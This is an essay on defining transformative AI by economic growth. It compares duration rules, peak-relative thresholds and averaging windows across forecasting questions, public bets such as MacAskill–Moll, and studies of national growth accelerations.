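# How Long Fast Growth Must Last to Count as Transformative AI

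## Growth milestones for transformative AI and why duration matters

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Researchers who forecast its arrival often express that effect as a roughly tenfold rise in the growth rate of world output, from about 3% a year to 20 or 30%. A milestone based on growth also needs a rule on duration, because an economy that grows by 30% in one year and then stops is very different from one that grows by 30% a year for a decade.

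### Why forecasters use growth

Two people could live through the same decade of AI progress and disagree about whether it was "comparable to the Industrial Revolution," with no fact to settle it. Economic output is easier to check because statistical agencies publish figures for it. This matters most to people who write forecasting questions and bets, because they need resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding who was right. In a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, the user nostramus called economic impact a "more concrete" way to classify AI systems than human-level ability. The question then quotes a definition by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, under which transformative AI brings growth of 20–30% a year.

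Defining transformative AI by growth also lets us use economic evidence to assess forecasts about AI. Cotra had put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80%. Her colleague Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asked whether economics gave strong reasons to reject such a high figure and concluded that it did not. Strong evidence that growth would stay at 3% a year until 2100 would have ruled out transformative AI this century, at least on the growth definition.

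### Output, compounding and doubling time

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Davidson gives an equivalent formula, world population multiplied by average income. Real GWP is adjusted for inflation. If every price rises by 30% and output stays the same, GWP in current prices rises by 30% but real GWP does not change.

The annual growth rate, g, is this year's output divided by last year's, minus one. Growth compounds, because each year's percentage applies to a total that already includes the earlier gains. After n years at a steady rate, output is (1 + g)ⁿ times its starting level. To find the doubling time, set that multiple equal to 2 and solve for n:

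doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in 0.693 / 0.0296, or 23.4 years. (The rule of thumb that divides 72 by the percentage gives 24.) The doubling time is 0.693 / 0.182, or 3.8 years, at 20% and 0.693 / 0.262, or 2.6 years, at 30%. The table starts each economy at 100.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
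|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 103 | 109 | 116 | 134 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 120 | 173 | 249 | 619 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 130 | 220 | 371 | 1,379 |

The bottom row shows why duration matters. If growth jumps to 30% for one year and then returns to 3%, the economy stays about eight years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Economists call this a level effect, meaning that output rises once and growth goes back to its old rate. Ten years at 30% multiply output almost fourteenfold, which would take 89 years at 3%. A permanent increase in the growth rate is called a growth effect.

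The comparison with the Industrial Revolution suggests a growth effect, meaning a lasting rise in the growth rate. World growth rose and, by Davidson's figures, has averaged about 3% a year since 1900. If growth had sped up for only one year in the 1780s, nobody would remember the Industrial Revolution as a turning point. But a 30% growth threshold with no minimum duration reflects only the size of the acceleration, not its persistence.

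### A rate with no duration attached

Several later writers take their milestone from Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which defines explosive growth as "> 30% annual growth of gross world product (GWP), occurring by 2100". The definition sets no minimum duration, so on a literal reading one year of 31% growth in 2099 would be enough.

Davidson does give a duration much later, in Appendix G, where he sets out his probabilities. He describes explosive growth there as "a period, lasting > 10 years and beginning before 2100", with growth above 30% throughout, and puts the chance of this at about 30%. The appendix also uses GWP per person, whereas the headline definition uses total GWP. His next category down, a "significant growth increase", requires more than 20 years above 5%.

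Davidson does not always require the growth to last ten years. In Appendix F he refers to "sustained > 30% growth" without saying how long it must be sustained. In Appendix A he imagines an economy that automates nearly everything except human care work. Output of other goods and services grows very quickly until care takes up most spending, and then overall growth falls back. Davidson calls this surge "explosive growth" even though his assumptions make it temporary, and he does not ask whether it would last ten years.

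The looseness about duration probably comes from the models Davidson studies, many of which have growth that keeps accelerating. One, by his colleague David Roodman, extrapolates from world output since 10,000 BCE and gives 2043 as its median date for the first year of explosive growth. In a model like that, growth tends to be even faster in later years, so a duration rule would add very little, but it starts to matter when the fast growth can end.

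There are also serious arguments for growth surges that end. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three routes to explosive growth, one of which is a burst of rapid automation whose effect on output is "possibly temporary". Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, which introduces that review, leaves open how long such an acceleration could last.

One of Davidson's reviewers, an unnamed economist, estimated in *Comments from reviewer* how long explosive growth could last before consumption reached a limit. The reviewer assumed that one person could consume at most $4 billion a year, roughly the recent annual rise in Bill Gates's net worth. Average output per person was about $23,000, and at 30% annual growth it would reach that ceiling in about 46 years, after which people might have little use for more. The reviewer concluded that explosive growth "for a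 few decades seems conceivable", and Davidson replied that better technology might keep it going for longer. The reviewer admitted that the calculation is very rough, but 46 years is far longer than the ten in Davidson's appendix. A boom that lasted until people had everything they could consume would easily pass his test, so the hard cases are booms that stop after a year or two.

Later accounts mostly give the growth rate but omit the other conditions. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, write of growth "north of 30% per year". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* attributes a 30% annual rate to Davidson and to Erdil and Besiroglu, omitting Davidson's ten years and the condition about earlier output in Erdil and Besiroglu's definition. The host of the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*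 asks for a "sustained period" but doesn't say how many years.

More conventional forecasts can be clearer about duration. In a 2023 forecast that appears in *forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs expect generative AI to add just under 1.5 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth "over a 10-year period" after widespread adoption. "Widespread adoption" leaves the start vague, but readers know how many years of data they need to test the forecast.

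Those ten years are an averaging window, the period over which someone averages growth before comparing it with a threshold. A long window can hide a short boom. Davidson cites a survey in which every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. He reads this as strong scepticism about explosive growth, which seems right for a long explosion. But if growth were 30% a year for five years and 2% for another seventy-five, it would average 3.6% over the eighty years. An expert could have expected that and still answered "below 5%". Ten years at 30% would raise the average to 5.1%, just above the threshold.

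### Rebound growth

Besides ignoring how long growth lasts, a threshold based only on the growth rate can count recovery from a disaster as explosive growth. Suppose a disaster cuts an economy's output from 100 to 75, and output climbs back to 98 the next year. Growth that year is 98/75 − 1, or 31%, which passes a 30% threshold even though output is still 2% lower than before the disaster.

Rebound growth is fast growth that only restores lost output. It looks impressive because the percentage is measured from a smaller base. An economy that loses a fraction d of its output and recovers all of it the following year grows by d/(1 − d) in that year. A 23% loss therefore produces a rebound of about 30%, and a 17% loss produces one of about 20%. Recessions, pandemics and wars can all cause falls followed by recoveries, though a fall this deep in world output would be extraordinary.

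Peak-relative growth avoids this false alarm by comparing output with its previous peak, the highest level it had reached in any earlier period, instead of with the previous year's level. In the example, the previous peak is 100, so peak-relative growth is −2%.

### Two jobs for one rule

People may add a duration rule to a growth threshold to exclude growth that is not new, such as the climb from 75 to 98, or to exclude growth that does not last, such as a single extraordinary year followed by a return to 3%. A rule strict enough for one purpose will not also serve the other.

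A rule could require one year of output at least 30% above the previous peak. This would exclude the rebound, but it would count a jump from 100 to 131 even if output then stayed at 131 for twenty years, because the rule sets no condition on what happens after the jump.

A rule that requires three consecutive years of growth above 30%, each measured against the year before, excludes a one-year jump but can still count a recovery. Suppose a catastrophe cuts output from 100 to 40, and reconstruction then raises it by 31% a year, to 52, 69 and 90. All three years meet the threshold, but the economy is still a tenth smaller than before the catastrophe. Output has also more than doubled from its low point, so a rule that required a doubling would count this case too, unless it specified where to start counting.

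Averaging growth over more years smooths out ordinary fluctuations such as business cycles, in which growth rises and then promptly falls. When Davidson built his own forecasting model, dividing the historical data into very short periods risked fitting the model to these cycles as if they were changes in long-run growth. Longer windows help much less with a deep collapse followed by a long recovery.

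A stricter rule excludes more false positives, such as rebounds that meet the rule but are not what it was meant to detect. But it can also produce false negatives by excluding events it was meant to detect. Suppose AI brought two years of 40% growth and growth then stopped. World output would have nearly doubled (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96), but a rule requiring five years above 30% would not be met. Whether that is a false negative depends on whether one thinks transformative AI has to make the world much richer or change how fast it gets richer.

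Researchers and question writers have settled on three main answers to how long fast growth must last. Erdil and Besiroglu accept a single year, provided that real GWP exceeds 130% of its highest level in all previous years. Others require growth to stay high for several years; Davidson, in Appendix G, requires more than ten. Under the third approach, output must double, or reach some other multiple of its starting level, within a fixed time. Cotra's definition is close to this, since it implies that the world economy more than doubles within four years.

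## One year is enough if output beats its earlier peak

Erdil and Besiroglu's one-year rule is easy to write down. Let Y be real output in some year, M the highest output of any earlier year, and θ (theta) the threshold, which is 0.30 in their definition. The year counts if

Y > (1 + θ) × M

M includes the previous year, so it can't be smaller than that year's output, and any year that meets the condition has also grown by more than 30% over the previous year. The reverse isn't true, because output can also grow that fast while rebounding from a slump. Replacing an ordinary growth test with a peak-relative one can therefore only exclude years, which may remove false positives or create false negatives.

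### The case for a single year

The rule needs only two numbers, this year's output and the earlier peak. Nobody has to choose an averaging window, decide when a boom began or prove that AI caused it. A rebound that only recovers lost output fails the rule, even if it lasts long enough to pass one that requires several years of fast growth.

The one-year rule also gives a result sooner. The first year's figures would show whether a boom that began in 2030 qualified, whereas under Davidson's ten-year condition nobody could confirm it until the 2040s.

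One year is enough because a qualifying year would add almost nine years of ordinary growth to the highest output the world had ever had.

Such a year would probably follow several years of rising growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect any rise from today's growth rate of about 2% to be gradual. They think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. But if growth does change gradually, a 30% year would follow years of perhaps 5, 10 and 20%. A one-year rule would then usually catch the late part of a longer acceleration, so leaving out a minimum duration might do little harm. This argument covers only the years before the threshold, though, and growth that built up slowly could still stop suddenly.

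### Two ways to repair a plain one-year bet

People trying to arrange a bet online took only a few messages to arrive at the condition that output must beat its earlier peak. A writer had put about 60% odds on AI pushing growth well above 10% a year. When a reader asked for a cash bet, the writer offered to bet that US GDP would grow by at least 10% in at least one of the next fifteen years. A critic thought this was far too timid for someone who expected such enormous changes.

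Another complaint was that a single year is too short a test, because a rebound from a recession or a freak year could produce 10% growth. The person who raised this suggested betting on whether growth would average less than 5% over the next ten years. Someone replied, agreeing that the bet should be protected from something like Covid and its rebound, but proposed measuring growth against output's previous all-time high instead.

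Measuring growth from the all-time high and averaging it over ten years can give very different results. Suppose US output grows by 10% in one year and by 2% in each of the other nine, with no recession. Output ends the fast year 10% above its previous record, which meets the all-time-high test, but the ten-year average is only 2.8%. Measuring from the all-time high therefore answers the complaint about recessions but not the one about freak years.

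The ten-year average addresses both halves, but the bettors may have to wait ten years for a result, and slow early years can hide a boom that starts late. Eight years of growth at 2% followed by two at 15% average 4.5%, so the sceptic would win the bet during the fastest peacetime growth in US history. The all-time-high test would detect that boom in its first year.

### Forecasting questions from 2020 to 2022

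Not all the early forecasting questions required output to beat its earlier peak. In January 2020 Barnett, a researcher who has written many of the questions and bets on this subject, posted Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020). Forecasters estimated the probability that world GDP would grow by at least 30% "in any of the subsequent 15 years". The headline question sets no condition on earlier output, so on its face a rebound would count. The community forecast, from 174 people, has stood at 58%. This figure is conditional on human-level AI being developed, and is not a probability that it will arrive by any particular date.

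The omission probably made little difference to that forecast, because few forecasters can have had in mind a disaster deep enough to produce a 30% rebound. It matters more at lower thresholds. Barnett's *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* (2020) followed a month later, and a related Metaculus question concerns the fastest growth the world will see in any single year of this century. The median answer to the related question was 11.2%, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 7.2% to 30.1%. A 6.7% loss of world output, followed by a full recovery the next year, would be enough to produce 7.2% growth. Someone could therefore forecast 7 or 8% while expecting nothing unusual from AI.

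Another Metaculus question does have the peak condition. Forecasters predict the year when world real GDP will first exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year, which is Erdil and Besiroglu's condition almost word for word. The median from 114 forecasters was January 2055. They were very unsure, putting a quarter of the probability before December 2035 and another quarter after 2123.

Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) concerns the first time world real GDP is "25% higher than every previous year". Forecasters date this relative to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of what people can do. The median of 63 forecasts was about four years after AGI, and the middle half ran from two years before it to almost fifteen years after. Many forecasters therefore expected the growth to come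 years after the technology, even with no requirement that it last. A duration requirement would add to that delay.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) lowered the threshold to 15%. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament over four months with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the probability that, by 2100, global real GDP in some year would "exceed 115% of the highest GDP reported in any full prior year". Rose Hadshar, in an analysis written with the institute, reports median forecasts of 2.75% for the superforecasters and 19% for the experts. These forecasts are now dated, since participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

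In a survey after the tournament, the institute again asked participants for the probability of a 115% year by 2100. It also asked for the probability by 2070 of "transformative AI", which it defined as any scenario with a 115% year. Participants therefore estimated the chance of the same event twice, with an earlier deadline when it was called transformative AI.

| Median forecast in the follow-up survey | A 115% year by 2100 | "Transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a 115% year |
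|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3% | 3.8% |
| All experts | 10% | 16% |
| Experts on AI | 5% | 15% |

All three numbers on the right are larger than those on the left, which is inconsistent because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The survey didn't reward accuracy, and some participants may have rushed, but it seems likely that many reacted to the words "transformative AI" and paid little attention to the arithmetic in the definition. The definition doesn't even require AI to be the cause. A precise growth rule is less useful if forecasters respond to the term instead of the rule.

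### Barnett's bets on 2043

By 2023 Barnett had used the peak condition in his own bets. The economist Bryan Caplan gives the terms of two of them in *Explosive Growth Bet* (2023). Barnett made the earlier bet with Ted Sanders, who saw very little chance that AGI would greatly accelerate growth by 2043. Barnett wins if, by 1 January 2043, real GWP "exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak value for any single year", or if world primary energy consumption does the same. With the energy condition, he could still win if AI transforms production but the price indexes behind real GWP fail to reflect it.

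If Barnett wins, Sanders pays him whatever $4,000 of VOO, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, has become worth since 1 July 2023. If he loses, he pays Sanders the value of $1,000 of the same fund. (The terms refer to that day's closing price. It was a Saturday, so they will presumably use Friday's.)

Caplan's bet with Barnett drops the energy condition but keeps the same GWP condition. If Caplan loses, he pays the value of $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 on 27 July 2023, while Barnett would pay the value of $500 invested the same way. The bet is off if either dies before it is settled. Caplan says they used shares because $2,000 in ordinary dollars will be a trivial sum by 2043 if Barnett is right.

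Both bets have odds of 4:1. Barnett risks $1 for every $4 he could win, so he breaks even on average if the probability p of a qualifying year is 20% (4p = 1 − p). He should expect to gain if he thinks the probability is higher than that, and his opponents should expect to gain if they think it is lower.

Barnett expects such growth because an AI workforce can expand much faster than a human one. Factories can turn out computing hardware faster than people can raise children, and copying software costs very little. Caplan replies that the real world has hundreds of bottlenecks, and he thinks the political ones are the worst. He asks how GWP could "more than double in a year" when builders wait a decade for permits. To win the bet, though, Barnett only needs GWP to rise by 30% in a year. Waiting a decade for permits would get in the way of that too, so Caplan's argument still has some force,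 but it addresses a much larger rise than the one in the bet.

Other forecasters have given the same condition very different probabilities. On Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024), 43 forecasters gave Caplan an 85% chance, which leaves 15% for a qualifying year before 2043. The Metaculus forecast for the first 130% year gave a 25% chance that it would come before December 2035. The two are hard to reconcile, because an event can't be less likely by 2043 than by 2035. Different people made the forecasts, possibly in different months, but the wording is too similar to explain the gap.

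Barnett also set up a series of markets on Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions, mostly with play money. He states his rule most fully in the 2043 market, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, which he ties to the Caplan bet. In his example, if the highest GWP up to the end of 2025 is $100 trillion, GWP in 2026 must exceed $130 trillion after adjusting for inflation. Traders have at various times put the chance at 45% for 2043, 36% for 2040 and 25% for 2035.

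The titles of these markets leave out the peak condition, and at least one trader overlooked it. The trader thought the recent record for annual growth was 9%, in 2020–21, but someone replied that the figure was only 2.6% when measured from the earlier peak.

Under Barnett's criteria, one qualifying figure from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the United Nations or another highly credible institution is enough, though Barnett may exclude figures he considers unreliable. If one institution reported 31% and the other two 28%, the 31% figure would count unless Barnett judged it unreliable. No agency will have published data on 2042 by New Year's Day 2043, and the 2043 bets don't specify what happens in the meantime.

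### The August 2026 bet, clause by clause

A more recent bet, described in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), settles most of these details in advance. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a year, measured from its previous peak. Andrew Ho and Benjamin Moll, the economist who wrote with Imas, win if it doesn't. The table compares their rule with the earlier ones.

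| Rule | What must grow | How far | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus question, January 2020 | World GDP | 30% in a year, with no peak condition in the headline | Within 15 years of human-level AI |
| Metaculus question, May 2021 | World real GDP | 25% above every earlier year | No deadline; forecasters date it relative to AGI |
| XPT, 2022 | World real GDP | Above 115% of the highest full earlier year | 2100 |
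| Barnett–Sanders bet, 2023 | Real GWP or world primary energy use | Above 130% of the previous yearly peak | 1 January 2043 |
| Barnett–Caplan bet, 2023 | Real GWP | Above 130% of the previous yearly peak | 1 January 2043 |
| MacAskill–Moll bet, 2026 | US real GDP per person, by quarter | At least 115% of the highest quarter up to a year before | Last quarter of 2033 |

The bettors use a single data series, the quarterly figures for real GDP per person from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). The figures are seasonally adjusted to remove regular patterns such as holiday spending. Because they measure output per person, immigration or a baby boom can't help the side betting on fast growth.

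The population figure must also count only humans. If official statistics ever included AI systems in the population, measured output per head could collapse while the economy boomed, since counting one AI system for every person would halve it.

The most important clause defines the previous peak. Output per person in the quarter being tested, Q, must be at least 15% above M, its highest level in any quarter "up to and including Q−4", the same quarter a year earlier. Output per person was at most M in Q−4 and is at least 1.15 × M in Q, so it must have grown by at least 15% over the year. Because it had never been above M before that year began, the whole 15% rise above M must have happened within the year, and none of it was recovery.

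The bet would have been very different with another reference point. If the peak could fall in any quarter before Q, it would usually be the quarter just before Q in a growing economy, so output would have to jump by 15% in three months, a pace of 75% a year. If the bettors had measured from the quarter in which they made the bet, ordinary growth could have decided it, because output growing at 2% a year rises by 15.4% between the third quarter of 2026 and the last quarter of 2033.

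Quarterly data also show bursts of growth that annual data can miss. Suppose output per person stays at 100 until the middle of 2030, grows by 4% a quarter for a year, and then stops at 117. The fast-growth side wins the bet, because output in the second quarter of 2031 is 17% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. But the average for 2031 is only 12% above the average for 2030, and the next year's rise is 1%. A 15% rule based on annual totals, like the one in the XPT, would miss this burst.

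The bet has a clause on revisions because the BEA publishes an early estimate of each quarter's output and then corrects it as better data come in. The fast-growth side wins as soon as a release shows a qualifying quarter, so a qualifying figure for the second quarter of 2030 would settle the bet that year. But if a release shows peak-relative growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors use the BEA's third estimate for that quarter. An early figure of 14.8% could still win if the third estimate came in at 15.1%. An early figure of 16% would win at once, even if it were later corrected to 14%. The bettors accept a small risk of a wrong verdict to get a quick one. If the BEA drops the series or the result is unclear, a neutral arbiter will decide.

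Moll and Ho win if no quarter has qualified by the time the BEA first publishes its figure for the last quarter of 2033, probably in early 2034. If that quarter is a close call, the decision again waits for the third estimate.

The three separate bets total $60,000 against $240,000, all at 4:1. MacAskill has staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Albanie and Cohen have each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. As with Barnett's bets, the break-even probability is 20%, but here it applies to a lower threshold, one country and a much earlier date. The bettors index the amounts to consumer prices, which protects what the money can buy but not its value relative to everyone's income, which Barnett and Caplan tried to protect by using shares. Someone who expects to be far richer in a fast-growth world may care less about winning $100,000 there, and might want a probability well above 20%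 before taking the bet. There is no escrow, so both sides are relying on each other's reputation.

The peak condition was missing at first. Moll proposed the bet on X on 14 August, and MacAskill suggested terms the same day. On 15 August Moll posted the clause that rules out a "recession rebound", which protected him from losing because of a deep recession followed by a recovery. MacAskill posted the clause about counting only humans that day, which protected him from losing because of a change in how statisticians count the population. Moll then posted the final agreement.

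A few weeks later, Moll and Imas described the bet as one that growth in US real GDP per person "will stay below 15% in every year through 2033". That is slightly wrong because it leaves out the peak condition. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 106 the next year, it would have grown by almost 18%, but Moll would not have lost, because 106 is only 6% above the old peak.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths for the US economy up to 2030. Total GDP grows by 15% a year only in the "extreme" scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. With even slight population growth, output per person would rise by a little less than 15%, close enough to the threshold that the bettors would have to wait for the BEA's third estimate to settle the bet.

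The threshold can also produce an odd result. If output per person grew by 14% a year for seven years, it would reach two and a half times its starting level, and the no-fast-growth side would still win. Any threshold leaves some cases just below it, but a one-year rule also doesn't count growth accumulated over several years. A rule that required output to double would count this case in its sixth year.

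Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* calls the bet a "genuine and important disagreement" and sides with Moll. More people seem to have joined since. By November, Moll stood to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), which relies on an account by the economist Arnold Kling. Both amounts had doubled since August. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had taken MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson had taken Moll's.

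### Fast growth that starts after a fall

The peak condition can exclude a real acceleration that follows a recession. Suppose output falls by 10%, from 100 to 90, and AI then raises it by 20% in a year, to 108. That is only 8% above the old peak, so the year fails a 15% test, although 20% growth would have passed without the recession.

In general, if output has fallen by a fraction d and then grows at a rate g, its peak-relative growth is

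(1 − d) × (1 + g) − 1

To pass a threshold θ in that year, the economy must grow by (1 + θ) / (1 − d) − 1, where d is the depth of the fall. The required growth rises quickly as d increases.

| Fall before the fast year | Growth needed to pass a 15% rule | Growth needed to pass a 30% rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% |
| 5% | 21% | 37% |
| 10% | 28% | 44% |
| 20% | 44% | 63% |

AI could itself cause a recession just before an AI boom. Moll and Imas say that cyber incidents that destroy economic value could keep AI from producing explosive growth, and they also doubt that there will be enough buyers for everything AI could produce. If either problem caused a slump before growth took off, the rule would be strictest just as the boom began.

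Defenders of the rule can answer that fast growth will pass the test if it continues. In the example, a second year at 20% takes output from 108 to about 130. The earlier peak is now 108, so peak-relative growth is also 20% and the year passes. In every year of growth after output passes its old peak, peak-relative growth equals ordinary growth. The rule therefore delays the verdict by about as long as the economy takes to recover, which is one year after a 10% fall. After a 25% fall, growth of 20% would take output from 75 to 90, then 108, then 130, and the third fast year would be the first to pass.

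Quarterly data shorten the wait. If output grows at a steady 20% a year from its low point of 90, it is 13% above the old peak after five quarters and 18% above it after six. It would meet the MacAskill–Moll test in the sixth quarter, only half a year later than if there had been no recession.

A single year of fast growth never counts under the rule. If output falls from 100 to 90 and then rises to 108, it has grown by 20% in a year, but ordinary growth of 2% would have brought it to 104 over the same two years. The boom has therefore left people only about 4% richer than they would have been. More than half of the 18-point rise was recovery, which can come from restarting idle factories and rehiring workers, without any new technology. It seems reasonable to leave out such a year in order to exclude ordinary rebounds.

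An alternative to the peak condition is to require that AI caused the growth. Manifold's *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* sets this condition for annual growth above 20% in at least one year in a developed country of more than two million people. A year of 21% growth after a recession could count if economists agreed that AI was responsible. But somebody would have to separate AI's contribution from the recovery's, and the market's resolution notes suggest looking for an analysis by bodies such as the OECD or the International Monetary Fund, or for a consensus among economists. That could take years and still end in disagreement, whereas a bettor can check the peak condition in a minute.

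The reply that growth will pass the test a year later works only if the bet allows another year. Suppose a recession cuts US output per person by 10% in 2032, and growth then runs at 20% from the last quarter of 2032 to the last quarter of 2033. Output per person would end 8% above its old peak, and MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen would lose the bet in early 2034. If growth continued at the same pace, the economy would pass their test in the second quarter of 2034.

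## Growth must stay high for several years

The peak condition excludes recoveries, but a windfall can still lift an economy far above its earlier peak for a single year. A small country might start pumping oil, grow by 40% in a year and then stop growing. We couldn't tell from that year alone whether the country had found a new way to grow. Several fast years in a row are better evidence of a structural change, a lasting change in how an economy produces things, because windfalls rarely come year after year.

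Averages over several years are also less noisy. Suppose annual growth varies randomly and independently around its trend, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The average over n years then has a standard deviation of 2/√n points, or about 0.9 for five years and 0.6 for ten. This makes it much easier to tell 3% growth from 5%, but hardly helps in detecting 30% growth, because ordinary noise is far too small to produce it. At a 30% threshold, the reason to require several years has to be that the growth could be real but brief.

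### An eight-year test for national economies

Development economists have faced this problem for decades, because growth in poor countries is so erratic. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005), in *Growth Accelerations*, looked for times when a country's growth picked up and stayed up. They used output per person, y, and set three conditions for an acceleration starting in year t:

1. Growth from year t to year t+7 is at least 3.5% a year.
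2. That rate is at least 2 percentage points higher than growth from year t−7 to year t.
3. Output per person in year t+7 is at least as high as in any year up to t.

They added the last condition "to rule out cases of pure recovery". They measured growth as the slope of the straight line that best fits the logarithm of output per person over the eight years. If several neighbouring years qualified as the start, they chose the one where a break in the trend fitted the data best. A second acceleration in the same country could count if it started more than five years after the first.

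Their data began in 1950 and covered countries with at least a million people. The test needs seven years of data on either side of an acceleration's start, so it could detect only accelerations that began between 1957 and 1992. They found 83, in 60 countries. Growth rose by 4.7 percentage points on average, and in a typical case output ended almost 40% higher than it would have been without the acceleration.

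Many of these booms ended soon after their eighth year. Hausmann and colleagues could follow 69 of them for another ten years. Growth stayed above 2% a year in 37 cases, slightly more than half. It slowed to between 0 and 2% in 16, including Brazil and Colombia, and output per person shrank in the other 16, including Nigeria and Algeria.

The cause of an acceleration helped predict whether it would last. Favourable external shocks, such as a jump in export prices relative to import prices, tended to start accelerations that did not last, while economic reform predicted ones that did. The same may be true of AI, so evidence about how AI is raising output could be a better guide to growth over the next decade than another year or two of growth figures.

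These countries are an imperfect guide to an AI boom, though, because most of them could grow by adopting technology that richer countries already had. The world as a whole can't do that. I would not treat the 37 out of 69 as odds for AI, but it shows that a boom can pass an eight-year test without being permanent.

The number of accelerations found depends heavily on the length of the window. Hausmann and colleagues call their choices "defensible, but admittedly arbitrary", and reran the test with other values.

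| Version of the test | Accelerations found |
|---|---|
| Original: eight years, 3.5% growth, 2-point rise | 83 |
| Five-year window | 125 |
| Ten-year window | 37 |
| Growth of at least 3.0% | 90 |
| Growth of at least 4.0% | 68 |
| Rise of at least 1.5 points | 93 |
| Rise of at least 2.5 points | 67 |

Raising either threshold by half a point removes about a fifth of the accelerations, but lengthening the window from eight years to ten removes more than half. Part of that drop occurs because a longer window leaves fewer possible starting years in the data. But it leaves only about four fewer out of 36, so most of the lost accelerations must have been too short or too weak to meet the thresholds over ten years. In this dataset, two extra years mattered more than an extra half point of growth, though people arguing about a growth milestone usually argue about the rate.

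Measuring growth over eight years reduces the effect of a single bad year, but the result can still depend on the dataset if sources disagree about the whole period. When Hausmann and colleagues repeated their analysis with World Bank figures, they could check 53 of the accelerations and found 40 of them again, though not always with the same starting date. In four of the others, growth rose in one dataset and fell in the other.

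The test is also easier to pass than "eight years of fast growth" suggests, because a single year of growth can meet all three conditions. Suppose output per person stays at 100 for a decade, jumps to 130 in one year and then stays there. If the jump falls in the middle of the eight-year window, the best-fitting line rises by 5% a year (ln 1.3 × 8/42 = 0.050). Growth before the window was zero, so growth has increased by 5 percentage points, and output ends well above its old peak.

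The peak condition in Hausmann and colleagues is also weak, since output only has to return to its earlier peak, while Erdil and Besiroglu require it to exceed that peak by 30%. If output per person falls from 100 to 80 and then grows by 3.5% a year for seven years, it reaches 101.8. This meets the weaker condition, although almost all of the growth was recovery.

### When a fast spell ends

Aizenman and Spiegel (2007), in *Takeoffs*, used a shorter window and looked only at countries that had been stagnating. They counted a country as stagnating if its output per person grew by less than 1% a year over five years, and as taking off if growth then exceeded 3% a year over a five-year stretch within the next ten years. They found 241 episodes of stagnation between 1950 and 2000, 131 of which led to a takeoff.

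Their definition has no peak condition, so a country recovering from a collapse can qualify. That may be why they found that takeoffs are more common after a war ends. Hausmann and colleagues used a peak condition and found no significant effect of armed conflict on accelerations. The studies also differ in other ways, so the peak condition may not fully explain the different results.

Aizenman and Spiegel treat a takeoff as over in the first year in which average growth since the start drops below 3%. By this rule, 46% of takeoffs lasted eight years or more, and the average takeoff lasted over nine years. But a strong start can keep average growth above 3% long after growth has stopped. If a country grows by 8% a year for five years and then not at all, its average since the start is still just above 3% in year 13, so its takeoff would count as long even though growth lasted only five years.

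A much stricter definition leaves very few cases. Aizenman and Spiegel report that William Easterly looked for countries that went from roughly zero growth to permanent growth above 1.5% a year, and found nine among 127. Aizenman and Spiegel considered permanence too strict a requirement, because a long boom leaves people better off even if the country later stagnates again. That view is reasonable for studying what makes people richer, but less helpful for judging whether the growth rate has changed for good.

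### Size multiplied by duration

Another approach is to let a faster rate make up for a shorter boom. Pritchett, Sen and colleagues (2013), in *Trillions Gained and Lost*, measure the size of a growth episode by how much higher output per person is at the end than it would otherwise have been. In logarithms, this is

magnitude = (growth during the episode − growth expected without it) × number of years

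Expected growth is difficult to estimate. The paper tries the country's previous growth rate, the world average, and a prediction based on the country's income and past growth, which is its preferred measure. Brazil grew by 5.16% a year from 1967 to 1980, against a prediction of 2.87%. Over thirteen years the difference adds up to 0.30 in log terms, so output per person ended about 35% higher than predicted. Brazil then stagnated for 22 years when the prediction was 4.02% a year, and the loss was 0.89 in log terms, or three times the earlier gain.

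By this measure, a modest acceleration that lasts for decades can outweigh a large but brief one. At the growth rates that AI forecasters discuss, a brief acceleration can also outweigh a long, modest one. If 3% is normal, one year at 30% has a magnitude of 0.23, about the same as twelve years at 5%. Someone who cares about how much richer the world becomes should therefore take a single 30% year as seriously as a twelve-year boom that economists would call sustained.

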